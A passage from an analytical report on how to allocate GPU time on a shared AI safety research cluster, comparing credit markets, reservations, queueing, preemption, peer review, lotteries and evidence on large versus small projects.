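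A flat price also wastes GPU time in this example. If every team spends what it can in the first fortnight, 27% of the cluster's hours go unsold because the only team that wants them has run out of credits. If the price could change, the operator would lower it until someone bought those hours.

| | Credits per GPU-hour | Pretraining run gets | Each small project gets | Unsold GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
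| Flat price, equal budgets | 1 | 2,775 | 2,000 | 23,241 |
| Changing price, equal budgets | 0.11 | 26,016 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Changing price, pretraining team has 83,241 credits | 1.94 | 43,008 | 1,434 | 0 |

With equal budgets, the changing price divides GPU time the same way max-min fairness does, so the pretraining run loses just as much if the small teams ask for more.

To get its full request in one fortnight, the pretraining team would need about 83,000 credits, as many as the thirty small teams have together. Sivan and colleagues count it as an advantage that an operator can give one team more credits without taking any from the others, but the others still lose GPU time because the price rises. If the operator gave the pretraining team 43,008 credits, enough for its whole run at the flat price, the team's own spending would help push the price to about 1.47, and the team would get only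 68% of the hours it needs. The proofs by Sivan and colleagues assume that no participant is large enough to affect prices, but a project that wants half the cluster would affect them.

Changing prices are also a problem for long runs, since a team that can afford 128 GPUs on Monday may not be able to on Thursday. Google's system checks only that a team can afford its bid for the next two hours, and it interrupts jobs somewhat more often than fixed allocations do. A pretraining team would do better to buy a two-week block in advance at a known price. The operator could auction a few such blocks each year and let teams compete for the remaining GPUs for their other jobs.

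### Who gets the first credits

Bidding can't settle how many credits each team should start with. In the last row of the table, the pretraining run gets half the cluster because somebody gave it thirty times the usual budget. The small projects get the same hours as they would if the operator had reserved that half for the run.

A high bid also doesn't show that a team's work matters more than another team's, because the team may only want this job more than its other jobs or have many credits. At Google, managers can settle such questions because everyone is supposed to work for the good of the company. Feeding America can use poverty as a measure of need. AI safety teams have no common employer and no accepted measure of a project's value, so a funder would have to choose between equal budgets and some form of merit review.

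This is a strong objection to replacing a review panel with budgets, but not to combining the two. The panel could set each project's budget once or twice a year, and the researchers could then decide when to use it.

Shneidman and colleagues suggest using real money, partly because people take it more seriously than an artificial currency. They acknowledge that researchers dislike losing computer time to someone with more money. This seems a good reason for a charitable safety cluster to follow Feeding America and keep credits separate from cash. Otherwise, well-funded labs could buy up the time meant for poorer ones.

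### Hoarding and expiry dates

Saved credits can exceed the GPU-hours available when researchers spend them, because the cluster can't store unused hours. If the thirty small teams each save 775 credits for four fortnights and then spend everything before the same conference, they will have about 176,000 credits for 86,016 GPU-hours. At a flat price, about half of their jobs will have to wait. If the price changes with demand, each hour will cost about twice as much as usual.

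People already put off their work on research clusters. Near the end of the first quarter of 2024, NERSC (2024) found that more than half of its projects had used less than 8% of their yearly time, and more than a fifth had used none. NERSC takes back half of the difference between what a project planned to use in a quarter and what it used. A project that planned to use 2,500 node-hours and used 1,000 loses 750, which NERSC can give to other projects. Other parts of the US Department of Energy set stricter limits. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, projects that have used less than 25% of their time by March 1, 2027, will lose half of what remains.

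Such rules can make a large run impossible if the team has to save for it. If credits expire after six months, the pretraining team can never hold more than about 36,000, well short of the 43,008 it needs. AuYoung, Chun and colleagues (2007), in *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation*, proposed a tax on savings instead, but a tax of 10% a fortnight would keep the team below about 28,000. A better solution is to let teams declare in advance when they expect to use their time. NLR, a US energy laboratory, allows this in its *Resource Allocation Reductions* (2026). A project can avoid a penalty for a slow start if it says in its application that it plans to do most of its computing late in the year.

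### Small groups and the work of bidding

Food bank directors worried that small food banks would bid badly against large ones with more staff. Feeding America offered to bid on their behalf and set up a committee to hear complaints. By the end of 2011, no food bank had used the bidding service except to cover a director's vacation, and the committee had never met. Small food banks used credit heavily, and later received 72% more food per client than large ones.

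Food banks can still lose the items they most want. In November 2025, a food bank in Missouri won a truck of snacks for 3,000 shares but lost a truck of baby formula that went for 40,000, more than the food bank's entire balance, according to Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025). A small safety lab could similarly be outbid for GPU time in the week before a major conference. A loan would help, as long as the lab didn't need to borrow before every deadline.

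Bidding also takes time that researchers would rather spend on experiments, and many would struggle to say what four hours of GPU time is worth to them. Software can do most of the bidding for them. At Google, researchers can set the highest price they will pay for a job, but most keep the default settings unless prices are changing quickly. AuYoung and colleagues ran auctions on two shared research systems and found that some users were unwilling or unable to wait for an uncertain result, so the team added an option to buy time immediately at a higher price.

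Auctions also give users new ways to cheat. At Google, teams bid for chips but pay only for jobs that run. A team could submit a job that is almost impossible to schedule, drive up the price for everyone else and pay nothing. Google relies on company policy to prevent this, but a cluster with users from many institutions would need technical limits and staff to enforce them.

A minute-by-minute auction is probably more trouble than it's worth for a cluster with 31 projects. Two or three price tiers, such as NCAR's, would take researchers a few minutes to learn and would let them spend more of their budget on a job before a deadline and less when they can wait. The operator could add a discount for quiet months, as NERSC did, and adjust the premium rate if too many people chose it.

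## How much capacity stands idle, and which rules fill it

Supporters of open queues argue that reservations and awards waste GPU time, because a GPU held for one project can sit unused for days while other researchers wait. An open queue would give it to the next job. Published records from large clusters support this argument where operators divide the machines into fixed blocks. The records also show that GPUs are often idle after a job has started, which an open queue does not prevent.

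### Unassigned, idle and inefficient GPUs

A GPU is unassigned when no job holds it. Operators can see this in the scheduler's records, and a better scheduling rule can often fix it. A GPU can also be assigned but idle, perhaps because a researcher has left a coding session open overnight or a program is still downloading a model. The scheduler counts such a GPU as occupied. Other GPUs run code so inefficient that most of the chip goes unused.

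Inefficient code is easy to miss because Nvidia's usual monitoring tool reports only how often a GPU is doing anything at all. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) reports that a program using just one of an A100's 108 processing units can show up as 100% utilization. A finer measure counts how many units are active. Published studies use both measures, so their utilization figures are not directly comparable.

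### What cluster records show

Several of the largest records come from outside universities. Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues (2019) studied 96,260 jobs on Philly, a Microsoft cluster, in *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads*. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied 3.36 million jobs on Helios, which belongs to the Chinese AI company SenseTime, in *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters*. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers Acme, where Shanghai AI Laboratory develops language models. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger system at Alibaba in *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*.

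Academic clusters are closer to what most safety researchers use. Li, Arora and colleagues examined MIT SuperCloud in *AI-Enabling Workloads on Large-Scale GPU-Accelerated System* (2022), and Sheinberg and colleagues monitored a Princeton cluster. Garénaux and Bodin analyzed Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer, in *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (2026). Lei, Fernandez and colleagues monitored a university cluster for AI research in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026).

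| Cluster | Period | GPUs | Use of the GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philly | 75 days in late 2017 | About 2,500 | Assigned GPUs were busy 52% of the time |
| Helios | April to September 2020 | 6,416 | Jobs held 65% to 90% of GPUs, depending on the cluster and hour |
| MIT SuperCloud | 125 days | 448 | In the median job, GPU utilization was 16% |
| Acme | March to August 2023 | 4,704 | Median activity of processing units was about 40% |
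| Princeton | 10 days in fall 2024 | 319 | Average activity of processing units was 29% |
| Alibaba | Six months in 2025 | 155,410 | Jobs held 93% of GPUs |
| Jean Zay, H100 section | One week each in October 2025 and March 2026 | 1,456 | Occupancy averaged over 90% |
| Lei and colleagues' cluster | February to March 2026 | 756 | In jobs of two hours or more, GPUs were active 61% of the time |

Most jobs are small, but large ones use much of the GPU time. At Princeton, 95% of jobs asked for a single GPU. On SuperCloud, 84% did, but the other 16% used half of the GPU-hours. On Helios, jobs on eight or more GPUs made up less than 10% of the total but used about 60% of the GPU time. On one of Acme's two clusters, pretraining made up 3% of jobs but used 94% of GPU time, while evaluation made up 93% of jobs and used less than 1%.

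Waiting times varied much more. On SuperCloud, 70% of GPU jobs started within a minute, mainly because MIT had bought enough GPUs to meet demand. At Princeton, the median wait was nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several. Only about a fifth of Princeton's jobs ran for at least half their time limit, which makes backfill less effective. On Philly, about 80% of the waiting time for multi-GPU jobs was due to free GPUs being scattered across servers. When two-thirds of Philly's GPUs were in use, fewer than 4.5% of its servers were empty, so a job that needed a whole server could wait while a third of the GPUs were free.

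Many jobs never finish. On Philly, 31% failed or were stopped by their users, and these jobs used 55% of the GPU time. On Acme, about 40% failed. Some of this time is useful, since researchers often start several versions of a training run and stop the ones that do badly. Such exploratory runs used 34% of SuperCloud's GPU-hours. Most crashes happen early and use little GPU time. On Acme, faulty hardware and other infrastructure problems caused only 11% of failures, but those failures accounted for 82% of the GPU time that failed jobs used.

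The commercial records apply only partly to a safety cluster. Philly and Helios predate today's large language models, and more than half of Alibaba's workload consists of models that answer live requests. Acme has a familiar mix of pretraining and evaluation, but it spends 94% of its time on pretraining, which few safety clusters would do. The academic records differ too. At Princeton, for example, chemists and chemical engineers used 61% of the GPU time. The cluster that Lei and colleagues studied is probably the closest match.

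None of the safety clusters described earlier appears to publish such records. CAIS could do so fairly easily, because it uses Slurm, which can log each job's size, wait time and outcome. MIT released SuperCloud's logs after removing or disguising details that could identify users, as Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021) explain in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*.

### Fixed shares and reserved capacity

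SenseTime's Helios clusters provide the clearest evidence that reserving GPUs for particular users wastes them. SenseTime gives each group its own nodes and doesn't lend idle ones to other groups. Hu and colleagues found that on one cluster in May 2020, two groups used more than 90% of their GPUs most of the time, while two others mostly used less than 65%. Jobs waited in the busy groups' queues while GPUs in the quieter groups sat idle.

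Microsoft avoided some of this waste on its Philly cluster. Each group had a quota, but the scheduler lent unused GPUs to any group that wanted more. Once 90% of the cluster was in use, the scheduler could stop jobs on borrowed GPUs and return those GPUs to the groups that had lent them.

Alibaba's departments reserve enough GPUs to handle busy periods and breakdowns, and their guaranteed jobs hold 68% of the total. Alibaba fills much of the rest with cheaper jobs that it may stop at any time, bringing the share held by all jobs to 93%. On the example's 256-GPU cluster, the same 25-point increase would fill another 21,504 GPU-hours a fortnight, more than the shortage of 16,992. A safety cluster would probably gain less, because it doesn't have to keep GPUs ready for customers.

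On Acme, the laboratory reserves most GPUs for pretraining and runs evaluations on the rest, so evaluation jobs wait the longest even though they are the smallest and shortest on the cluster. About 30% of Acme's GPUs were idle, but the record doesn't show how many of those were reserved.

Giving each researcher a private machine would probably waste even more. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) estimates, without having measured it, that average utilization would be below 30% under this arrangement, because researchers use their GPUs heavily during training and hardly at all between experiments.

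An award of GPU-hours doesn't have to leave GPUs idle. Under Canada's target shares, for example, if the award's holders submit no jobs, the next job in the queue runs instead. The objection that reserved time leaves GPUs idle therefore applies strongly to fixed blocks of machines but only weakly to awards used through a shared queue.

### Idle time inside jobs

Even if every GPU were assigned a job, much of the cluster would still be idle. In the longer jobs that Lei and colleagues monitored, GPUs had no program loaded 24% of the time. Another 15% of the time, a program was loaded but did almost nothing, in stretches of at least five seconds. If the same were true of a cluster with 95% of its GPUs assigned, only about 58% would be active at a typical moment.

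Some jobs hold GPUs while they download a model or prepare data. Researchers could do this beforehand in a CPU-only job, and the operator could keep popular models on shared storage.

Evaluation jobs can leave GPUs idle at the start and end. In one coding test on Acme, the GPU spent 29.5% of the job waiting for the model and data to load, and another 19% waiting while CPUs checked the programs the model had written. The laboratory moved the checking into separate jobs and made loading more efficient, and it then finished batches of evaluations up to 1.8 times as fast. Many safety evaluations also send a model's answers to another program for grading, so the same approach should work well on a safety cluster.

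Interactive sessions, in which a researcher writes and tests code while holding a GPU, can waste even more. They made up 3.5% of SuperCloud's GPU jobs but took up 18% of its GPU-hours, because they usually stayed open until a limit of 12 or 24 hours. In at least three-quarters of them, average GPU utilization was about zero. On the example cluster, 18% of a fortnight's GPU-hours is about 15,500, nearly the whole shortage.

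The operator could allow each researcher only one session, or close any session that hasn't used its GPU for an hour. But someone returning from a long meeting would then have to reload the model and might lose unsaved work. Li, Arora and colleagues suggest moving such sessions to slower, cheaper GPUs. Operators should still measure the problem before imposing strict limits. At Princeton, jobs that never used their GPUs took up only 2.8% of the assigned time.

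### Sharing one GPU

Several small jobs can sometimes share a GPU. About 75% of single-GPU jobs at Princeton never used more than 20% of the GPU's memory and kept less than 20% of its processing units active on average. Sheinberg and colleagues conclude that operators could run many of these jobs on shared GPUs.

Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a chip into isolated slices. An 80-gigabyte A100 can provide three 20-gigabyte slices, enough for three researchers to study their own copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. But each researcher gets less than half of the chip's computing power, and the operator has to clear the GPU before changing the slices. Another Nvidia feature, Multi-Process Service, lets programs share a GPU without fixed slices, but the programs can slow each other down.

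Alibaba lets jobs share a GPU, but its users rarely choose this. Li, Yang and colleagues attribute this to interference between programs and to the large amount of memory that language models need. On one of Acme's clusters, half of the GPUs had more than 75% of their memory in use, which would leave little room for a second job. A safety cluster could reasonably share GPUs for debugging and small interpretability experiments, and give fine-tuning and pretraining jobs whole GPUs.

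### Many researchers, one loaded model

Interpretability researchers can also share a model. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University with money from the US National Science Foundation, keeps large open models loaded on its GPUs and lets researchers examine them over the internet. An experiment works as follows:

1. The researcher writes a short program on her own computer using a software library called NNsight. The program names a model, gives it a prompt, and specifies which internal signals to record or change.
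2. NNsight sends these instructions to the service.
3. The service runs the prompt through the loaded model and carries out the researcher's instructions at the layers she chose.
4. It sends back the results she asked to save.

Other researchers' requests go to the same copy of the model. A change to the internal signals affects only the request that contains it, because the model's stored parameters stay the same.

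Sharing one running copy of a model with 70 billion parameters can save a lot of GPU time. The model takes up 140 gigabytes, so a researcher might hold four A100s to have room for her experiment. If she keeps them for a ten-hour working day, she uses 40 GPU-hours, even if she spends most of the day reading results. A shared copy that runs day and night uses 96 GPU-hours a day, so it uses less GPU time than separate copies once three such researchers use it each day.

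If too few people use the shared copy, it becomes another idle GPU job. Alibaba's live services have a similar problem, with a median of only 6% of their processing units active, although many of these services run other kinds of models. The shared service can't replace a cluster for pretraining, and researchers can use only the models it hosts. The operator of a safety cluster could keep one or two popular models loaded and remove any that get few requests.

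### Why full occupancy is a poor goal

An operator who fills every GPU will make researchers wait much longer. In the simplest queueing model, one machine runs jobs in the order they arrive, and both the arrival times and the job lengths vary at random. The average wait is:

mean wait = mean job length × load / (1 − load)

At 80% load, a job waits four times the average job length, and at 95% it waits 19 times that length. The wait grows so sharply because a nearly full machine has little spare time to clear the backlog after a busy spell.

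A cluster does better than a single machine because a job can start on whichever node comes free first. The table below applies the standard formula for many machines to the example cluster's 32 nodes, assuming each job needs one node and lasts a day on average.

| Load | Mean wait with one machine | Mean wait with 32 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 days | 36 minutes |
| 90% | 9 days | 3.4 hours |
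| 95% | 19 days | 10.4 hours |

Waits are much shorter on the cluster, but they grow about 17-fold between 80% and 95% load. A job that needs 16 nodes at once would wait far longer. Researchers also tend to submit jobs in bursts, so waits are longer than the formula predicts.

Records from Jean Zay show a similar pattern on some machines. Garénaux and Bodin set aside most of the large bursts and compared the remaining jobs. On the main group of older V100 GPUs in October 2025, jobs that started within 45 seconds had arrived when occupancy averaged 61%, compared with 89% for jobs that waited longer.

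Raising the example cluster's load from 80% to 95% would provide about 12,900 more GPU-hours a fortnight, worth $25,800 at two dollars each. The cluster would run about 426 day-long jobs in that time, and each would wait nearly ten hours longer. If researchers earn $2,500 a week and lose just one hour of work to each delay, the lost work is worth about $26,600, slightly more than the added GPU-hours. Researchers with other work to do may lose less, but those who need one result before they can plan the next experiment could easily lose more.

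### Preemptible jobs and checkpoints

Preemption lets an operator keep the cluster nearly full while limiting how long higher-priority jobs wait. Suppose ordinary jobs use 80% of the example cluster and low-priority jobs fill another 15%. When an ordinary job arrives and no node is free, the scheduler stops a low-priority job and gives its GPUs to the new one. Ordinary jobs then wait about as long as they would at 80% load, even though 95% of the cluster is in use.

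Researchers pay for this with lost work. Alibaba calculates the cost of stopping a job as:

GPU-hours lost = number of GPUs × hours since the last checkpoint

Stopping a job on eight GPUs that saved a checkpoint 45 minutes ago would lose 6 GPU-hours of work. Stopping a job on two GPUs that last saved two hours ago would lose 4, so the scheduler should stop that one if two GPUs are enough. Alibaba's scheduler also tries to keep low-priority jobs off nodes where it has often had to stop them. Together, these measures cut low-priority jobs' completion time by 24% compared with a simpler scheduler that stopped jobs at random.

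Warning a job before stopping it can save most of the work it would otherwise lose. Alibaba gives each low-priority job up to 60 seconds to save its state and exit. Jobs take 13 seconds on average, and fewer than 5% run out of time. Fully fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters produces about 112 gigabytes of state, so saving it within a minute requires storage that can write nearly 2 gigabytes per second. Fine-tuning with LoRA leaves much less data to save.

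Preemption works poorly for large pretraining runs. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* argues that such jobs take too long to recover. An operator can instead reserve nodes for the run and let preemptible jobs use any gaps. If the example's 128-GPU run crashes at midnight and nobody restarts it until eight in the morning, 1,024 GPU-hours are available for other work. Evaluations and sets of small experiments would suit these gaps well if researchers write them to stop and resume. The operator can encourage this by charging less for preemptible time and supplying example code.

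### Deadlines, expiring awards and rented GPUs

SuperCloud's operators noticed that use of the cluster often increased before the deadlines of ICML and NeurIPS, two major machine learning conferences, and that researchers asked for larger allocations. They don't say how large the increases were. There also seems to be no good evidence on how much capacity is free after a deadline.

Daily and weekly patterns are better documented. Occupancy on Helios fell by only 5 to 8 percentage points at night, because many training jobs kept running. On Jean Zay, some of the older GPUs were less busy on weekends in October 2025, but the H100s stayed nearly full. Operators of popular clusters therefore can't count on much idle GPU time at night or on weekends.

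Award deadlines may also cause surges in demand. Garénaux and Bodin suggest that the end of award periods in October and April may have increased demand on Jean Zay. NERSC found that most of its projects start the year slowly, which also points to a later rush.

Suppose every award on a cluster lasts a year and ends on the same day, and each project uses 20% of its GPU time in the last month. The average month's share is 8.3%, so demand in the final month would be 2.4 times the average. If a twelfth of the awards ended each month instead, total demand would be about level all year, but reviewers would have the same trouble comparing proposals as under rolling review.

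The operator can also take back unused time partway through the year, as NERSC does, but this can hurt a team that was delayed by illness or late data. It gives researchers a reason to run unimportant jobs just before the cutoff, too. Asking teams for a revised schedule before reducing their awards would avoid some of this harm but take more staff time.

For short peaks, renting GPUs may be cheaper than buying them. Renting 51 GPUs for a fortnight would cover the example's shortage of 16,992 GPU-hours and cost about $34,000 at two dollars per GPU-hour. If the operator bought that many GPUs for two busy fortnights a year, they might sit mostly idle for the other 48 weeks. But rented machines need their own software setup and copies of the data, and prices could rise before a major conference if many other labs need GPUs too. The operator would do best to rent for small, self-contained jobs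 and keep the large training run on its own cluster, where the nodes already have fast connections.

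## Can reviewers pick the best projects, and do a few large ones beat many small ones?

Keeping GPUs busy helps only if the projects running on them are worth the time. Merit review assumes that experts can tell in advance which projects will do well. Reserved blocks assume that one large project can be worth more than the small ones it displaces. Nobody appears to have tested either assumption on a safety cluster, so the best evidence comes from medical grants, telescopes and machine learning papers.

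### Review scores and later results

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks grant applications by percentile, with lower scores for better ones, and generally funds them in that order. Among 137,215 grants that it funded between 1980 and 2008, a score about 10 points worse was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents building on the work. These gaps remained between applicants in the same field and year with similar publication records, experience and institutions, so the reviewers had apparently learned something from the proposals that wasn't in the CVs.

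Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and found the scores much less predictive. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in output. If the NIH could afford only half of these grants and chose by score, a grant in the top half for citations would have a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% if the choice were random. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

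Both results can be true. With more than 100,000 grants, a small average difference is easy to detect even if the outcome of any one grant is nearly unpredictable. Fang and colleagues had also excluded most of the weaker grants, and reviewers seem better at spotting weak proposals than at ranking good ones. A safety committee with 30 sound proposals and room for 21 has to rank good ones. Neither analysis could show what the rejected applications would have produced.

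### How much reviewers agree

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied the NIH's review procedure and had 43 reviewers assess the same 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree on how good the applications were, and the outcome seemed to depend more on who read an application than on the research it proposed.

A much larger study found some agreement, but not much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analyzed reviews from four Norwegian funders, starting from a set of 134,991. They measured reliability, the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single review, it was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several reviews helps, according to a standard formula in which r is the reliability of one review and k is the number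 of reviews:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

At the Research Council of Norway, where the reliability of a single review (r) was 0.23, averaging three reviews would raise reliability to 0.47, and averaging eleven would raise it to 0.77. Researchers often treat 0.75 as good, and the four funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach that level.

A cluster operator probably doesn't need that many reviewers. Suppose the committee wants to choose the projects that a very large panel of experts would choose. If scores follow a bell curve, the committee's improvement over a random choice is proportional to the square root of the scores' reliability. One reviewer per proposal would get 48% of the possible improvement, three would get 69% and eleven would get 88%. The example's thirty small projects would need 90 reviews with three reviewers each, or 330 with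 eleven. Even a very large panel of experts can still be wrong about which research will matter.

Better-informed reviewers may not agree more. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists in an application's field to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15% more. The researchers suggest that specialists notice more points on which informed people differ. Something similar could easily happen in AI safety, where experts favor different lines of work. Consistently harsh or lenient reviewers accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so training them would probably do little to raise agreement.

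Reviewers agree more often about weak proposals than about strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the top ones. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which covers a European fellowship program, reports high agreement overall and suggests that this is partly because the proposals were strong. If nearly every proposal gets a high score, reviewers can give similar scores and still disagree about how to rank them.

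### Telescope time

Telescope time, like GPU time, is lost if nobody uses it, and popular telescopes also get far more requests than they can meet. At ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, requests have exceeded the available time by more than seven to one.

The ALMA telescope used expert panels until 2019, when it needed 158 reviewers who each read about 100 proposals. Since 2021, applicants have done most of the reviewing. Each team names a reviewer, who ranks ten proposals from other teams, and ALMA combines the ten rankings that each proposal receives. If a team doesn't return its reviews, its own proposal is disqualified. *Telescope time without tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009) had suggested review by applicants partly because nobody who reads more than 100 proposals can grade the last by the same standard as the first.

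*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compared review by applicants with review by panels, using more than 20,000 proposals. When two applicants ranked the same pair of proposals, they agreed on which was better 56% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Panel members agreed no more often than that before they met. After discussion, their agreement rose to between 63% and 71%, but some may have deferred to a confident colleague. About 26% of the proposals that applicants reviewed got the best possible rank from one reviewer and the worst from another.

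So applicants were about as consistent as experts working alone, and they cost less to organize. Other reviewers rated 10% of the written reviews as low quality, but students' reviews were about as good as senior researchers'.

The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, had both a panel and the applicants themselves review about 140 proposals in the humanities and cultural studies. The foundation reports that eight of the ten proposals the applicants recommended also reached the final stage of the panel review. RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes to deliver* reports that under applicant review, each person spent about 60% less time reviewing, while each proposal got at least three times as much attention.

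Applicants who review each other's proposals would have more reason to mark down rivals at a small safety cluster than at ALMA. ALMA receives about 1,600 proposals a year, so lowering one competitor's rank hardly improves a reviewer's own chances, but with 31 projects it could decide who gets the last available slot. The operator could avoid this by having each round's applicants review the proposals for another round.

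Telescopes also provide some evidence on hiding applicants' names. Reid (2014), in *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection*, found that men had a higher success rate than women in each of 11 rounds of proposals for the Hubble Space Telescope. Over roughly that period, the rates were 23% for men and 19% for women, according to *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2019). In 2018, Hubble's operators began hiding the names of applicants and reviewers from each other, and in the first such round women had a slightly higher success rate than men (8.7% vs. 8.0%).

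A gap that small in one round could be chance, though many people took it as proof that anonymity works. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) reports that men were ahead again from 2019 to 2021. It also reports a significant increase in the number of first-time project leaders, which matters more for a field with many independent researchers. ALMA began hiding names when it switched to applicant review, so its data can't separate the two effects.

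A safety funder can't keep applicants anonymous throughout the review, because reviewers need to know who is on a team to judge whether it can manage a two-week training run. The funder could ask reviewers to score the research question before they see who is on the team.

### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can't reliably rank the good proposals, a funder can use a partial lottery. Reviewers reject the clearly weak proposals and sometimes approve the clearly outstanding ones, and the funder draws lots among the rest.

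Funders hope choosing partly by lottery will save time and reduce bias. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) describes a scheme for small humanities and social science grants in which every application that passes a quality check enters a draw. About 60% pass. After the scheme began in 2022, applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage went from 13% to 19% of applications and from 11% to 17% of awards. Because the two shares rose together, most of the change in awards probably came from who applied and not from how the Academy chose. The Academy doesn't yet know how the research turned out.

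Britain's Natural Environment Research Council draws lots only among proposals just below its top band. NERC (2025) found that the gaps in success rates by sex, ethnicity and disability were all smaller under the lottery than in its earlier schemes, but each change was small enough to be due to chance. A lottery can't undo bias in how reviewers sort proposals before the draw.

Lotteries can also reduce the effort that goes into applications. In an ordinary competition, applicants keep polishing their proposals to beat each other, and they get less for that effort as success rates fall. In a partial lottery, they only have to qualify for the draw. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) shows mathematically that an applicant's return then depends on the fraction of proposals that qualify, not on how many of those win. A German program held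 its lottery before the review, so reviewers read only the proposals drawn. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) estimated that this cost 68% less than a conventional review.

Suppose the pretraining run gets its block on the 256-GPU cluster, and 21 small projects can have their full 2,000 GPU-hours each. Reviewers find 12 of the 30 small proposals outstanding and three weak. The other 15 could draw lots for the nine remaining places, giving each a 60% chance. GPU time is easier to divide than a telescope observation or a salary, so the operator could instead give all 15 teams 1,200 GPU-hours each. A lottery makes more sense when a partial award is useless, such as when two equally promising pretraining runs need the same block.

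### Large grants and large teams

If reviewers can't tell which of two good projects is better, a funder takes a bigger risk by putting most of its GPU time into one of them. That risk may still be worth taking if large projects yield more per GPU-hour.

In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) compared funding with scientific impact among university researchers in three disciplines funded by Canada's natural sciences and engineering council. They measured impact by the number of articles each researcher published over four years, the citations to those articles, the citations to the most cited one, and the number of highly cited ones. Researchers with more money had only slightly more impact. Each added dollar generally went with a smaller gain than the last, so impact per dollar was lower for researchers with large grants. Those who also had money from a second federal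 council were no more productive than those who didn't.

Other research supports concentrating funding. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* points out that a few scientists produce a very large share of important work, that past performance predicts future performance, and that small groups often lack the critical mass for major advances. Some equipment, such as a particle accelerator, is useless at half the size. Fortin and Currie studied individual researchers, so their results provide little evidence about projects that need such equipment.

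A better-known argument for small projects concerns the size of teams. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), an early version of a 2019 article in *Nature*, Wu, Wang and Evans argued that small teams open up new directions while large ones build on existing work. They used the disruption index, which is based on who cites a paper later:

D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

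Here A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only the references. If a paper replaces earlier work, people stop citing that work and D approaches 1. If people keep citing the two together, D is negative. The average D fell steadily as teams grew.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that this happens mostly because large teams cite more references. The longer a paper's reference list, the more likely it is that a later paper citing it also cites at least one of those references, which moves the later paper from A to B. When they randomly deleted references until papers from every team size had lists of similar length, they found that disruption rose with team size. It also rose on a new measure that compares a paper with one of its references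 at a time and averages the results.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied the same month that almost everything counts as disruptive under the new measure. Their example is a Nobel-winning 1995 paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of very cold matter, in sodium soon after another group had made one in rubidium. The paper scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on the new measure. They also compared papers with equal numbers of references and found that those with several authors were still more likely than solo papers to have very low scores.

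The dispute is unresolved, but it matters less for a cluster than it may seem. Both sides accept that large teams produce some of the most important science, and team size is a poor guide to computing needs, since three people can use 128 GPUs and thirty can share one. Even the original study attributed part of the difference to the topics teams choose and the resources those topics require. The most useful finding for a funder may be that small teams' contributions can take a decade or more to show, which Lin, Li and Wu (2025) reported in an earlier defense of the result, *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*.

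### GPUs and citations in machine learning

Machine learning papers offer more direct evidence because many report which GPUs the researchers used. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted this information from 13,921 papers at three leading language processing conferences. For each paper, they multiplied the number of GPUs in its largest setup by the peak speed of one GPU.

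From 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by this measure accounted for 84% to 90% of all reported computing power but only 27% to 32% of citations. On average, papers in that group had 21 to 36 times as much computing power as other papers and 1.5 to 1.9 times as many citations. After the researchers controlled for other differences between papers, ten times as much computing power was associated with a citation rank only 3.5 percentile points higher.

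*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025) studied 5,889 accepted papers on large general-purpose models and found that the median paper used four GPUs. Papers that used more computing power tended to have more citations. When papers were grouped by the stage of model development they studied, only those on pretraining used significantly more GPUs than the rest.

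These correlations could mislead in either direction. A famous lab has more GPUs and also gets more citations for unrelated reasons, which would make GPUs look more useful than they are. On the other hand, the figures are rough. Chen and colleagues' measure treats eight GPUs used for an hour the same as eight used for a month. Of 140 papers that Hao and colleagues could check with an author, 46% had used more GPUs than they reported. Neither study can show how many large runs failed and never led to a paper.

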